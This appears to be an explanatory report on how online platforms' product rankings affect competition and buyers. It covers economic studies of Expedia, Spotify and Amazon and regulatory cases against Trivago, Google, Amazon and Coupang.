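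In some markets, there is evidence against the argument that good new products reach buyers quickly despite the recommender. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen found in *Platform Power Struggle* that the share of Spotify's new-music promotion going to independent labels rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify used its growing number of playlist slots to try out proportionately more independent songs, and a slot on these lists had a large effect on streams. This shows that a platform can overcome incumbency bias when it chooses to, but Spotify may have had its own reasons for relying less on the major labels, and a shop without such reasons might not do the same.

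The Netflix experiment is also evidence that recommenders don't always strengthen the market leaders. But the least popular titles hardly benefited, so new sellers, who start with little data, may gain little from recommendations. The experiment can't show how recommendations affect prices, because subscribers pay nothing extra for each film.

Buyers can benefit from a recommender even when it weakens competition. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations, and Competition* that recommenders can raise concentration and prices, but can also match people with better products and reduce how much they have to search. If a recommender raises the price of a blender by €3 but leads the buyer to one worth €10 more to them, the buyer still gains €7. To test the competition argument directly, researchers could give randomly chosen new sellers extra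 exposure, then track prices and those sellers' survival for a year or more.

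## When does a platform gain from an order that is worse for buyers?

Recommenders can weaken competition without anyone intending it, but a platform may also choose an order because it earns more that way. A booking site that takes a percentage of each sale earns more from an expensive room than from a cheap one, so putting expensive rooms first can increase its earnings if it doesn't lose too many bookings as a result.

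Greminger separates two effects of such a change. Suppose a site lists room A first and a more expensive room B second, then swaps them. Let pA and pB be the prices, and let dA and dB be the extra demand each room gets from being first rather than second, as a share of visitors. Then

change in sales revenue per visitor = (pB − pA) × dA + pB × (dB − dA)

In this invented example, room A costs €100, room B costs €150, and an extra 4% of visitors book A when it is listed first. The first term is the price effect. If both rooms gained equally from the top place, swapping them would only move bookings from the cheaper room to the more expensive one. The second term is the demand effect, which is negative if B gains fewer bookings from the swap than A loses.

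| Visitors B gains from first place | Price effect | Demand effect | Change in revenue per visitor | Change in bookings per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | +€2.00 | €0 | +€2.00 | 0 |
| 3% | +€2.00 | −€1.50 | +€0.50 | −1 |
| 2% | +€2.00 | −€3.00 | −€1.00 | −2 |

In the middle row, the platform's interests may conflict with its buyers'. Revenue rises by 50 cents per visitor, although one visitor in 100 who would have booked a room now doesn't. In the last row, the site would lose money by promoting the expensive room.

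### Why Expedia had little reason to push expensive hotels

Expedia's randomly ordered searches look more like the last row. For hotels that are average in other respects, Greminger estimates that moving a cheap one (at the 10th percentile of prices) up one place raised its chance of a booking by about 0.013 percentage points, while moving an expensive one (at the 90th percentile) up one place raised it by only about 0.0025 points. By the formula above, putting the expensive hotel first would raise revenue only if it cost more than five times as much as the cheap one.

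This pattern fits the explanation that people stop scrolling before they reach the hotels lower on the list, since an appealing hotel that goes unseen would lose more bookings than a less appealing one.

Greminger then used a model of scrolling, clicking and booking to simulate different orders. One, designed for buyers, ranked hotels by how worthwhile it would be for a traveller to discover them. For another, designed for revenue, Greminger filled the list from the bottom up, testing each hotel in last place, leaving there the one that gave the highest total revenue, and repeating this for each place above. The table compares both with a random order.

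| Change from a random order | Expedia's own order | Order designed for buyers | Order designed for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.40% | +5.88% | +10.54% |
| Bookings | +1.83% | +12.09% | +9.78% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.43% | −5.54% | +0.70% |
| Consumer welfare per visitor | +$0.02 | +$0.11 | +$0.08 |
| Consumer welfare per person who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

The order designed to raise revenue barely raised the average price. It made money mainly by helping more people find a hotel they wanted, so buyers gained too. The results were similar when travellers didn't realise the order had changed. Greminger concludes that the conflict between the platform's and buyers' interests is limited, and that regulators' worries about platforms exploiting uninformed consumers may not be warranted.

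That conclusion depends partly on which orders are compared. Both designed orders beat a random one, but the one designed for revenue would earn the platform about 4.4% more than the other and leave people who book $2.90 worse off on average. For a large travel site, that is a lot of revenue to give up. The platform's interests therefore conflict with those of buyers, although the order designed for revenue still gives buyers part of what they would gain from the other.

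The order designed to benefit buyers also produced the most bookings. This is reassuring about sites such as Airbnb, which rank listings mainly by the predicted chance of a booking.

### What is a better order worth to buyers?

The best order for buyers depends on more than how good each hotel is. *Online Search and Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis et al., 2022) gives each product a search index, which measures how likely people are to look at it, and a utility index, which measures how much they would value it after looking. People search as in Weitzman's model, with the search index in place of the reservation value, so they choose the product for which the lower of its two scores is highest.

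Suppose a first place in the list adds 35 points to a hotel's search index in this invented example:

| Hotel | Search index | Utility index | Lower score | Lower score if listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known chain | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Small hotel with dull photos | 50 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| Hotel with misleadingly good photos | 95 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Travellers book the chain hotel whether the site lists it first or boosts no hotel, so giving it the top place doesn't help them. If the site lists the small hotel first instead, they open it and get a room worth 85 rather than 80. Compiani and colleagues call products like the small hotel "diamonds in the rough". A platform that cares about buyers should promote them and rank the clickbait lower.

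The three main estimates of what buyers would gain from a better order all use the same Expedia records, but they seem to differ widely. Ursu reported in 2016 that ranking hotels by their estimated value to travellers would be worth an average of $28.69 to each person who books, or about a fifth of the price. Compiani and colleagues estimated the gain from their ranking at 78 cents. Greminger's main estimate is 11 cents.

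Much of this gap arises because the estimates cover different people and use different baselines. Ursu counted only people who booked, whereas the two smaller figures are averages over everyone who searched, most of whom booked nothing. Ursu compared the new order with Expedia's, as did Compiani and colleagues, but Greminger's 11 cents is a gain over a random order. The last column below makes the estimates roughly comparable.

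| Study | Reported gain | Compared with | Rough gain over Expedia's order per person who books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ursu (2016) | $28.69 per person who books | Expedia's order | $29 |
| Compiani and colleagues | $0.78 per search | Expedia's order | $20–23 |
| Greminger | $0.11 per search, or $12.20 per person who books | Random order | $10 |

Different estimates of search costs explain much of the remaining threefold difference. In Ursu's estimate, travellers on average save $12.59 in search costs, gain $10.99 from better-matched hotels and pay $5.11 less. The $12.59 depends on an implausible estimate that opening a hotel's page costs a traveller more than $100. In Greminger's model, looking at one more hotel in the list costs about 2 cents, so a better order saves people only a few cents of scrolling. Without the savings in search costs, Ursu's estimate falls to about $16.

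The studies also disagree about whether a platform would lose revenue by ranking options in buyers' interests. In Ursu's 2016 simulations, ranking by value to travellers raised revenue by 1.5–4.6% in three destinations and cut it by 5.1% in the fourth. According to Greminger, Ursu's 2018 article found a revenue loss in three of the four, and a later version of the work by Compiani and colleagues found that a revenue-maximising order would substantially harm consumers.

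Greminger traces this disagreement to the models. Ursu's model and that of Compiani and colleagues build on Weitzman's, in which people see the whole list from the start and lower-ranked options only take more effort to inspect. People would then open a low-ranked hotel only if it looked especially promising, so they would book it more often after opening it. But in searches with randomly ordered results, the chance of a booking after a click was the same all the way down the list. When Greminger fitted both kinds of model to the data, the Weitzman version underestimated how much bookings fall with position and missed how that fall differs between cheap and expensive hotels. A model with that flaw overstates how much a platform can increase sales of expensive hotels by moving them up.

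This is a good argument for Greminger's finding of a smaller conflict, because bookings determine revenue, but it isn't decisive, because the Weitzman version fitted clicks better. All of these figures are also simulations of what travellers would have done in 2012 and 2013. Evidence from another site, Travelocity, is consistent with Greminger's. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* found that ranking hotels by their value to consumers could significantly increase the search engine's revenue.

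### When the platform earns more from some sellers

Greminger's model leaves out sponsored slots and assumes that the platform takes the same percentage of every sale. Expedia also doesn't own the hotels it lists. Where these conditions don't hold, a platform can profit from promoting a product that fewer buyers want.

The same formula shows this if the platform's earnings per sale replace the price. Suppose products A and B cost buyers the same. Product A earns the platform €15 per sale, and putting it first leads an extra 4% of visitors to buy it, which earns the platform an extra 60 cents per visitor. The table shows how much the top place would have to increase demand for product B for the platform to prefer putting B first.

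| How the platform earns from B | Demand B must gain |
|---|---|
| Same commission, €15 | 4.0% |
| Higher commission, €20 | 3.0% |
| Same commission, plus a fee of €0.20 per visitor for the top place | 2.7% |
| Platform's own product, with a margin of €40 | 1.5% |

In the last row, the platform would put its own product first even if that product attracted less than half as many buyers in the top place as A would. These incentives differ from the incentive to promote expensive hotels. A higher price often comes with something buyers value, such as an extra star, but a higher commission gives buyers nothing and may even lead the seller to charge more.

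Payments for placement are common, as the Danish competition authority's search results showed, but how much they harm buyers is less clear. The paid order may not be much worse than the unpaid one if the hotels that gain most from a high place, and so can afford to pay most for it, are also the ones travellers like best. But a hotel can also afford a high bid because it has a large profit margin on each room. The Bing study of brand searches gives one example of paid prominence that did little for users, many of whom clicked on rivals' ads and quickly returned.

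Selling advertisements can also give a platform a reason to match buyers with products less well. *Separating Advertising and Marketplace Functions of E-commerce Platforms* (Zhang, Kwark and colleagues, 2025) models two sellers who bid for the more prominent of two slots, with the winner paying the loser's bid. If the platform can tell that a shopper prefers seller A, A might bid €2 for the top slot and B only €0.40, so the platform collects €0.40. If nobody knows which seller the shopper prefers, both might bid €1.20, and the platform collects €1.20. Better targeting therefore reduces its advertising income.

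Commission, by contrast, gives the platform a reason to improve targeting. When each seller appears first to the shoppers who already prefer it, neither can win many customers by cutting its price. Prices therefore stay higher, and the platform earns more commission on each sale. An independent advertising firm would earn no commission, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it would have no more reason than the platform to improve targeting, and possibly less.

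That makes it hard to say whether splitting the two businesses would help buyers, who might get lower prices but worse matches. The paper's abstract says that separation would hurt consumers and benefit sellers, but its introduction says the opposite. The model can show that the two sources of income conflict, but not who would gain from separating them.

### When buyers can't easily leave

A platform keeps its order close to buyers' interests mostly because it could otherwise lose the sale. Compiani and colleagues point out that if every visitor were certain to buy something, the platform would do best to show only the product that earns it the most.

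In Compiani and colleagues' model, the platform should show every product that earns it at least as much per sale as the average visitor brings in, counting visitors who buy nothing as zero. Suppose a site has three rooms that earn it €10, €20 and €30 per booking. If only 5% of visitors book, the average visitor brings in about €1. Showing the €10 room is then worthwhile, because most of the people who book it would otherwise have left. If every visitor books regardless of which rooms the site shows, the €10 room only takes bookings from the more profitable rooms.

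In the study's data, only 3–4% of Expedia's visitors made a purchase, which helps to explain why the order the study designed for buyers also raised revenue, by 14 cents per search. The result may not carry over to a shop where customers have already paid for a year's free delivery, or to the only app store on a phone, because those customers are more likely to accept what they find.

A platform can also make leaving less attractive to buyers. Hunold and colleagues found that hotels appeared lower in online travel agents' results when they charged less on a rival site (cited in Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025, *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, a report for the Norwegian competition authority). This gives hotels a reason not to offer a better price elsewhere, even if no contract forbids it, so travellers have less to gain from checking other sites.

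The travel agents may not have intended to penalize hotels for offering lower prices elsewhere. Someone who finds a room for €90 on another site is less likely to book it for €100 on this one, so a ranking system that only predicts bookings would also move that hotel down.

### When sellers change their prices

The simulations of better orders hold prices fixed, but sellers can change their prices in response to a ranking. In data collected from Expedia's website, Eisfeld found that a hotel ranked higher when it lowered its price. Such a ranking gives hotels a reason to cut prices beyond the bookings that a lower price attracts by itself. If a platform gave price less weight, hotels would have less reason to cut prices, and buyers could be worse off even if the new order matched them with better rooms.

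eBay provides the best-known real example of a platform changing its ranking in this way. Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues (2018), in *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, studied a redesign of its search in 2011. Before the change, someone looking for a particular video game saw a mixed list of offers, and price was only one influence on the order. Afterwards, shoppers first chose the exact product and then saw sellers' offers for it, mostly with the cheapest first. Sellers competed harder on price, and prices fell. The model that Dinerstein and colleagues had estimated from browsing data, in which sellers' margins were around 10%, explained most of the change.

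The redesign suited products that are identical whoever sells them, because the cheapest offer is then usually the best. A later randomised test at eBay showed that ordering offers well is much harder when products differ. Putting the cheapest hotel or second-hand coat first could save buyers money but leave them with something they like less.

Recommending similar products can raise or lower prices. In a model by Garcia Pires and colleagues, a shopper is unsure how well a product will perform and learns about it by looking at alternatives that share some of its features. The model finds that these recommendations increase competition and lower prices in mature mass markets, but raise prices and leave consumers worse off in young niche markets, even if the recommender is unbiased. One plausible reason is that people who become confident that an unusual product suits them are less willing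 to switch to save money.

This result is theoretical, but it has some support from travel sites. Garcia Pires and colleagues cite a study by Kaye, which found that personalised rankings helped travellers discover less popular hotels and let hotels charge more. A platform that takes a percentage of the price would gain from both effects, while buyers would gain only from the first.

### Measuring self-preferencing

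A platform's incentive to distort an order is strongest when it sells its own products alongside those of rivals. Favouring its own products is called self-preferencing. This has led to several legal cases, but economists have found it difficult to measure because a platform's own products may deserve to rank highly.

Most of the evidence is about Amazon. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded the search results they saw. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable features. This boost in prominence was 30–60% as large as the boost sponsored products received.

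Waldfogel (2024) compared more than eight million search results from Amazon's sites in different countries. On average, Amazon's own products ranked 24 places above similar products from other sellers, according to Garcia Pires and colleagues. A gap that large could easily put a rival's product on another page.

These comparisons have the same weakness as raw data on position effects. Researchers can match products only on features they can observe, such as price and customer ratings. If 6% of shoppers who see Amazon's own batteries buy them, and 4% of those who see a rival brand with the same price and rating buy that brand, an order designed purely for buyers might still put Amazon's first, because shoppers may trust the brand more or expect an easier refund.

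Timing offers a way around this problem. In September 2023, the European Commission designated Amazon as a "gatekeeper", which made it subject to stricter rules. Waldfogel found that the advantage of Amazon's own products shrank afterwards. Buyers' tastes are unlikely to have changed at the same moment, so the drop suggests that Amazon had some control over the advantage and chose to reduce it. It doesn't show that the earlier order was worse for buyers, however, because a company under scrutiny might also demote own-brand products that people like.

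Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) question whether rank in search results is the right measure. They measured a product's visibility across the whole site, including recommendations and other placements, and found little evidence of systematic self-preferencing on Amazon's sites in three countries. Their surveys also suggested that more visible favouritism might not change what people buy. Survey answers are weak evidence about this, since people who click on the first acceptable result may not know that its position influenced them.

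Both sets of findings can be right, because Amazon could favour its own brands in search results while other sellers get more exposure elsewhere on the site. Which measure matters more depends on where on the site people find what they buy. If most purchases start with a search, bias in the search results could affect sales even if total visibility is balanced.

A platform's own products can also gain an advantage from a ranking formula that treats every seller alike, and inspecting the formula alone would not reveal it. Garcia Pires and colleagues note that many recommenders match products to people using descriptions of brand, type and features. The platform knows which details its system uses and can fill them in completely for its own products, while outside sellers have to guess. Better descriptions bring early exposure and sales, which a feedback loop can amplify.

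Even proven self-preferencing harms buyers only if they end up with worse products or higher prices, now or later. In theoretical work discussed by Garcia Pires and colleagues, Motta shows that self-preferencing can reduce total welfare by hiding better or cheaper alternatives, even if sellers have other ways to reach customers. A longer-term worry is that rivals will stop entering the market or improving their products. Lee and Musolff (2025) studied the effect on entry in Amazon's Buy Box, the single featured offer on a product page. They found that Amazon biased it towards its own offers, but that this didn't substantially deter new sellers. Sellers may keep joining because Amazon has so many customers that even a disadvantaged place there is worth having. If so, entry alone would be a poor test of whether buyers are getting the best offer.

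## Which harms have regulators considered, and what did their cases show?

A platform can profit from its ranking without harming buyers, so regulators need a way to tell when a ranking is unfair. In its 2021 paper *Algorithms*, the CMA calls a ranking unfair if a firm changes it for commercial advantage in a way that "ultimately degrades or misrepresents the offering to the consumer".

Suppose a booking site moves a hotel from sixth place to first because the hotel agreed to pay 20% commission instead of 15%. If the hotel is worse value than the five it overtook, the site has degraded the list. If the site calls the hotel "recommended" and doesn't mention the commission, it has misrepresented the list, even if the hotel is good. If the hotel is as good as the others and the site says plainly that payment affects the order, the change probably isn't unfair by this definition.

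Regulators can prove that a site misrepresented its ranking much more easily than they can prove that it made the ranking worse. They can compare what the site tells people with how its algorithm works, but to prove that the ranking got worse, they have to know what people would have chosen from a different list.

The CMA's 2022 paper *Online Choice Architecture* describes three kinds of harm from design in general. Design can distort people's choices, so that they overspend, buy something unsuitable or stop looking too soon. It can also weaken competition, because firms have less reason to offer good quality and a low total price if they can win sales through design instead. And a firm with market power can use design to keep that power, extend it into another market or exploit it. The CMA thinks these harms can persist even in competitive markets.

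### Is there evidence of price steering?

Platforms can distort choices through price steering, which means showing more expensive products to people thought willing to pay more. Each product costs the same for everyone, but these people have to look harder to find the cheaper ones.

In a hypothetical example, a site offers a €100 room and a €130 room, and lists the more expensive one first for travellers it classifies as well off. If this leads ten in every 100 of them to book the more expensive room instead of the cheaper one, the group pays an average of €3 more per person. If the more expensive room is better, those ten travellers each lose less than the extra €30 they pay. For example, if it is worth €20 more to them, they each lose €10.

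The CMA warned in 2021 that steering could have much the same effect as personalised prices and be harder to detect. It cited the European Commission's finding that most of the shopping sites the Commission checked personalised their rankings, but this shows only that sites can steer consumers. A hotel site that personalises its ranking by showing larger rooms to families may raise the average price on the page even if that isn't the aim.

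Direct evidence is scarce and mostly old. In 2012, the Wall Street Journal reported that the travel site Orbitz was showing Mac users different and sometimes costlier hotels than Windows users, after finding that Mac users spent more per night. Orbitz said it didn't charge the two groups different prices for the same room, and that anyone could sort by price.

Hannák, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, compared what real users and test accounts saw on 16 American sites and found some personalisation of prices or results on nine. Expedia and Hotels.com steered some users towards more expensive hotels, but apparently as part of A/B tests, so the study does not show that they targeted wealthier users.

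In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published early findings from a study of firms that sell pricing tools. Its staff gave the hypothetical example of a shop that identifies someone as a new parent and puts higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of results. This kind of price steering is a plausible harm, but few people have looked for it on a large scale, and none of the main ranking cases depends on it.

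### How far each case has got

The main cases have reached different stages. A court's finding carries more weight than a regulator's finding that is still under appeal. In an undertaking or commitment, a company promises to change its conduct, which settles the case without a ruling on whether it broke the law.

| Case | Complaint | Legal status | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking sites, UK | Sites did not make clear that commission affected the order | Undertakings without admission | Sites agreed to changes in 2019 |
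| Trivago, Australia | The site misled people about its top offer | Court finding, upheld on appeal | Court set a penalty of A$44.7 million in 2022 |
| Google Shopping, EU | Google favoured its own price comparison service | Finding of abuse, upheld on appeal | Fine is final; damages disputes continue |
| Google Search, EU | Google gave nine of its own services more prominence | Regulator's finding | Commission is assessing Google's changes |
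| Amazon's Featured Offer, EU and UK | Amazon favoured its own offers and those of sellers using its logistics | Commitments without a finding | Some EU commitments run until late 2027, others until late 2029 |
| Coupang, South Korea | Coupang moved its own products up the ranking | Regulator's finding | Under appeal |
| Amazon, US | Amazon buried cheaper sellers and filled results with poor advertisements | Allegations | Trial due in March 2027 |

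### Hotel booking sites in the UK

The CMA began investigating hotel booking sites in 2017. It found that on some sites, the commission a hotel paid affected the search results, and that the sites had not made this clear. A traveller could easily have mistaken the order for a neutral recommendation.

The CMA was also worried about messages such as "X other people are viewing this hotel right now", because those people might have been looking at different dates or room types. Such messages encourage people to book quickly, so they may strengthen the effect of position by stopping people from reading further down the list. The CMA also looked at discount claims and hidden charges, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the ranking.

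In February 2019, Expedia, Booking.com, Agoda, Hotels.com, ebookers and Trivago gave formal undertakings to change their practices, including by telling people when payments affected the order of results. The CMA was concerned that the sites might be breaking consumer protection law by misleading people or leaving out important information. The companies cooperated but didn't admit to breaking the law, and no court ruled on whether they had.

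The CMA cited general research on position effects to explain why the order mattered. It gave no figure for what travellers had lost in its 2021 account of the case, and the case doesn't show that they booked worse hotels. The CMA still had good grounds for requiring disclosure, since people can't allow for a commission they don't know about.

### Trivago and the cost of the top offer

The Australian case against Trivago comes much closer to measuring a loss. Trivago compares the prices that different booking sites charge for the same hotel. For each hotel, it displayed one offer most prominently, in large green type, and put the others beside it in plainer type or behind a link. In its television advertisements, Trivago said the site would help people find a good price.

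The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Trivago to court in 2018, arguing that people would assume the prominent offer was the cheapest, or the best in some other way. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click. According to the CMA's summary of the case, Trivago's algorithm gave significant weight to which sites paid more, while Trivago presented its comparison as impartial.

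Computer scientists for each side gave evidence on how the algorithm worked. Trivago's data showed that in 66.8% of listings, the algorithm ranked an offer first when a cheaper one was available. Trivago argued that the top offer didn't have to be the cheapest, because the algorithm weighed price against other things that matter to travellers.

That defence has some merit, because one site's offer may include breakfast or free cancellation while another's doesn't. But an algorithm based only on what travellers value would not include the fee that Trivago collects. The Federal Court found in January 2020 that Trivago had misled people in breach of Australian consumer law, and Trivago lost its appeal later that year.

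In April 2022, the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million, less than the roughly A$58 million the ACCC said it had earned from clicks on offers that weren't the cheapest for the hotel. The ACCC also said that the people who clicked on those offers had overpaid by about A$38 million.

The A$38 million figure in the Trivago case is the clearest estimate of consumer loss in any of these cases. It is more credible than most estimates of what bad rankings cost consumers because the offers were for the same hotel. If Trivago highlights an offer of A$200 for a hotel that another site sells for A$180, a consumer who books it probably loses most of the A$20 difference.

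The estimate still depends on what people would have done otherwise. Some might have chosen the more expensive offer anyway because of its terms or because they trusted that booking site. The 66.8% figure is also limited because it counts listings and doesn't show how large each price difference was.

### Google Shopping

In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission was concerned mainly with harm to rivals. Comparison-shopping services collect offers from many online shops so that people can compare prices. Google displayed results from its own service in boxes with pictures at or near the top of the search page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary links, which Google's algorithms were prone to push down. Those algorithms didn't apply to Google's own boxes.

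The Commission decided in June 2017 that Google had abused its dominant position in general search, and fined the company €2.42 billion. It found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

The Commission used several kinds of evidence about clicks to show that this mattered. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top one received about 35%. The first result on the second page received about 1%.

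Those raw figures don't separate the effect of position from that of relevance, because Google tries to put the most relevant result first. To address this, the Commission cited evidence that moving the top result to third place reduced its clicks by about half. That drop is large but believable, since in Expedia's randomly ordered lists the odds of a click were about a third lower in third place than in first. The drop is also far smaller than the 35-fold gap between the top of the first page and the top of the second, which reflects both position and relevance.

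The third kind of evidence was traffic. Visits to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany since the conduct began in each country. When Google demoted certain rivals, their traffic suddenly fell by as much as 85% in the UK, 92% in Germany and 80% in France. A gradual change in people's habits would not easily explain a sudden fall after a demotion, although before-and-after comparisons can mislead when other things are changing.

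Google replied that people searching for a product want to reach offers quickly, without being sent to another search site. It said that its boxes were an improvement for shoppers and merchants, and that Amazon was a strong competitor. This argument is serious because a shopper who finds a good kettle in Google's box with one click isn't harmed when a rival site loses the visit.

The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. The Court of Justice accepted that Google's conduct was abusive in the particular circumstances, but it didn't ban self-preferencing in general. The circumstances that made the conduct illegal included how much rivals depended on Google for visitors, how hard it was for them to replace the traffic they lost, and the position effect, shown by evidence that users click mostly on the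 first few results.

The Commission showed a large shift in clicks from rivals to Google. It argued that weaker rivals could lead to higher prices and less innovation. It didn't measure how much more shoppers had paid, and the law required it to show only that the conduct could harm competition.

Later damages claims have raised the question of when the abuse ended. According to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*, Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that it had acted after the fine to stop disadvantaging rivals. A Stockholm court reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by Klarna Technologies, and PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* puts Google's loss there at £950 million. Such awards compensate rivals for lost profits and don't repay shoppers.

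### Google Search under the Digital Markets Act

The Commission brought its second case about Google's search results under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for very large platforms that took effect for Google in March 2024. This case covered much more than shopping. The European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search ranked Google's own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies.

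PPC Land counts nine such services in the decision, covering shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games. The games include solitaire, which people can play on the results page.

The lodging results show what the Commission objected to. Someone who searches for a hotel may see an interactive map with pins, a calendar, a guest selector and a list of up to four places to stay. A rival comparison site can appear in an enhanced box, but it can't offer a comparable link to its own map from the page. Both may be on the first screen, so counting positions in the list would miss most of the difference. The Commission therefore compared how often each service appeared, how much information and how many pictures it showed, and what people could do with it.

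The Commission also objected to Google making rivals become its business partners, without good reason, to get equal prominence. According to PPC Land, the Commission thought this turns a competitor into a supplier for Google's own service. For example, only comparison-shopping services can bid for slots in the unit that shows product advertisements, but advertisements that lead to a comparison site rather than a shop fill an insignificant fraction of those slots.

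Alphabet, Google's parent company, argued that these units are simply modern search results, because a map or a price can answer a query better than a link. It also said that another company's service counts as similar only if people use it as an alternative, and that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rival services, suppliers or users.

The Commission rejected all three arguments. It judged each unit by what people can do with it, so it treated a tool for filtering and comparing hotel offers as a separate service from search. It also said it did not have to investigate the effects or harm when judging how serious the breach was. Reduced prominence alone could count against Google, because the affected services would otherwise have been easier to see.

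The Commission found unequal treatment, but did not establish that users lost money or ended up with worse hotels. It had to prove less than in Google Shopping, so the case adds less to what is known about consumers. Some people may well prefer Google's map to a page that gives every comparison site similar space, while others may find a cheaper room with the equal layout, on a site they would have overlooked.

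The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced the fines on 23 July 2026. Of the total, €460 million was for the search results, and the rest was for restrictions on how app developers could tell customers about offers outside Google's app store. The search fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 10%. The Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the law.

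Google had 60 days to comply, a deadline of 21 September if counted from the date of the decision. If it fails to comply, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49 million a day on the 2025 figures.

The decision covers the measures that Google introduced in March 2024, which Google had not changed further. In its announcement, however, the European Commission said that Google had started testing new displays for shopping, hotels and flights, and called them "substantial progress towards compliance". Both accounts can be true, because a test doesn't change the displays for everyone.

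On the day of the decision, travel industry groups welcomed the finding in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) but said that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved. Five days later, Euronews reported in *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026) that rivals were preparing to seek compensation.

### Amazon's Featured Offer

The same concern applies more strongly to Amazon's product pages, because only one seller's offer gets the main purchase buttons. Amazon now calls this position the Featured Offer, though many people still call it the Buy Box.

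The European Commission said that the Buy Box produced the vast majority of sales on Amazon's marketplaces. This is strong evidence that winning the Buy Box matters, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the position. If Amazon usually picks the cheapest offer with the fastest delivery, that offer would sell well even without the Buy Box.

The Commission preliminarily concluded that Amazon had abused a dominant position by using rules that favoured its own retail business and sellers who paid for its storage and delivery services. The Commission was also concerned that Amazon's retail business used private data about other sellers. Amazon disagreed but offered to change its practices.

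The Commission made Amazon's commitments legally binding in December 2022 and closed the case without finding an infringement. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Featured Offer, and to show a second offer when it differs enough from the first in price or delivery. The promise to show a second offer and some related promises about Amazon's Prime service run for seven years, and the rest for five.

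In the UK, the CMA accepted similar commitments in November 2023. Amazon agreed to apply fair conditions when choosing the Featured Offer, and an independent trustee monitors what it does. Again, Amazon did not admit breaking the law.

Because both cases ended early, neither authority had to prove that buyers paid more or received worse products. Still, a biased choice between sellers of the same product could clearly harm buyers. If Amazon features its own €25 kettle when another seller offers the same kettle for €22 with equally fast delivery, a buyer who uses the main button loses €3. But if the other seller takes a week to deliver, some buyers will gladly pay the extra €3. To measure the loss, an authority would need each offer's price, delivery time and reliability, and an estimate of how much buyers value each of these.

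### Coupang

In South Korea, the main dispute is about whether customers understood what a ranking represented. Coupang, the country's leading online retailer, sells its own brands and other goods it buys and resells, and also lists products from independent sellers. Its Coupang Ranking list included all three kinds of product.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) announced in June 2024 that Coupang had manipulated this ranking to put its own products higher. The KFTC also objected to reviews that Coupang's employees had written. According to Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties*, the accusation is that about 2,000 employees posted around 70,000 reviews of Coupang's own-brand products. Kwon, Seok and Yeom, in *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands*, report that the KFTC fined the company and decided to refer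 it to prosecutors.

Such reviews could also start a feedback loop, because any extra sales they produced would look like evidence that the product deserved its place.

The KFTC treated this as inducing customers by deception, which South Korea's competition law prohibits. The case therefore concerned both misled consumers, as in the Trivago case, and harm to other sellers, as in the Google cases.

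Coupang defended its ranking as a service that recommends good, affordable products that arrive quickly. Asia Business Daily's *'140 Billion Won Fine' Coupang Says "Fair Trade Commission's Measures Are Outdated"* reports that the company said it spends tens of trillions of won a year buying products directly so that it can deliver them quickly and guarantee free returns. If customers value these things, a ranking designed for them should give Coupang's own stock some advantage. This is a much weaker justification for reviews written by employees.

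The KFTC had evidence on sales as well as clicks. It reported that total sales of the promoted products rose by about 76%, which suggests that the higher rankings changed what people bought, although a comparison over time can't rule out other causes. The increase also doesn't show whether buyers were worse off. To show that, the KFTC would need evidence that the products buyers passed over were cheaper or better, once delivery and returns are included.

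The KFTC later raised the fine from 140 billion won to 162.8 billion won. Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Delivers Decision Document to Coupang* explains that the KFTC added about 11 months of sales to its calculation because it considered the conduct to have lasted from February 2019 until the end of its review. The KFTC also ordered Coupang to stop manipulating the algorithm and using employees to post reviews.

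Coupang sued in September 2024 to cancel the decision, and paid the fine in the meantime. The appeal was still under way in June 2026, when the two sides argued over whether a ranking should reflect a platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality (Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*). They also disagreed about the meaning of a Supreme Court judgment on Naver, a Korean search company that the KFTC had fined for favouring its own shopping service.

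"Objective quality" is a hard standard to apply because a shop has to weigh delivery a day sooner against a lower price, and customers don't all agree on which matters more. A court could more easily judge whether Coupang told customers that it was promoting its own products and whether the reviews were what they appeared to be.

### The American case against Amazon

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in the market for online superstores and in the services it sells to merchants. Several of the allegations are about which products people see. No court has yet ruled on whether they are true.

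The most important allegation is that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less on other sites. According to the FTC, Amazon can remove a seller from the Buy Box or rank its products so low in search results that hardly anyone finds them. This gives sellers a reason to raise their prices elsewhere.

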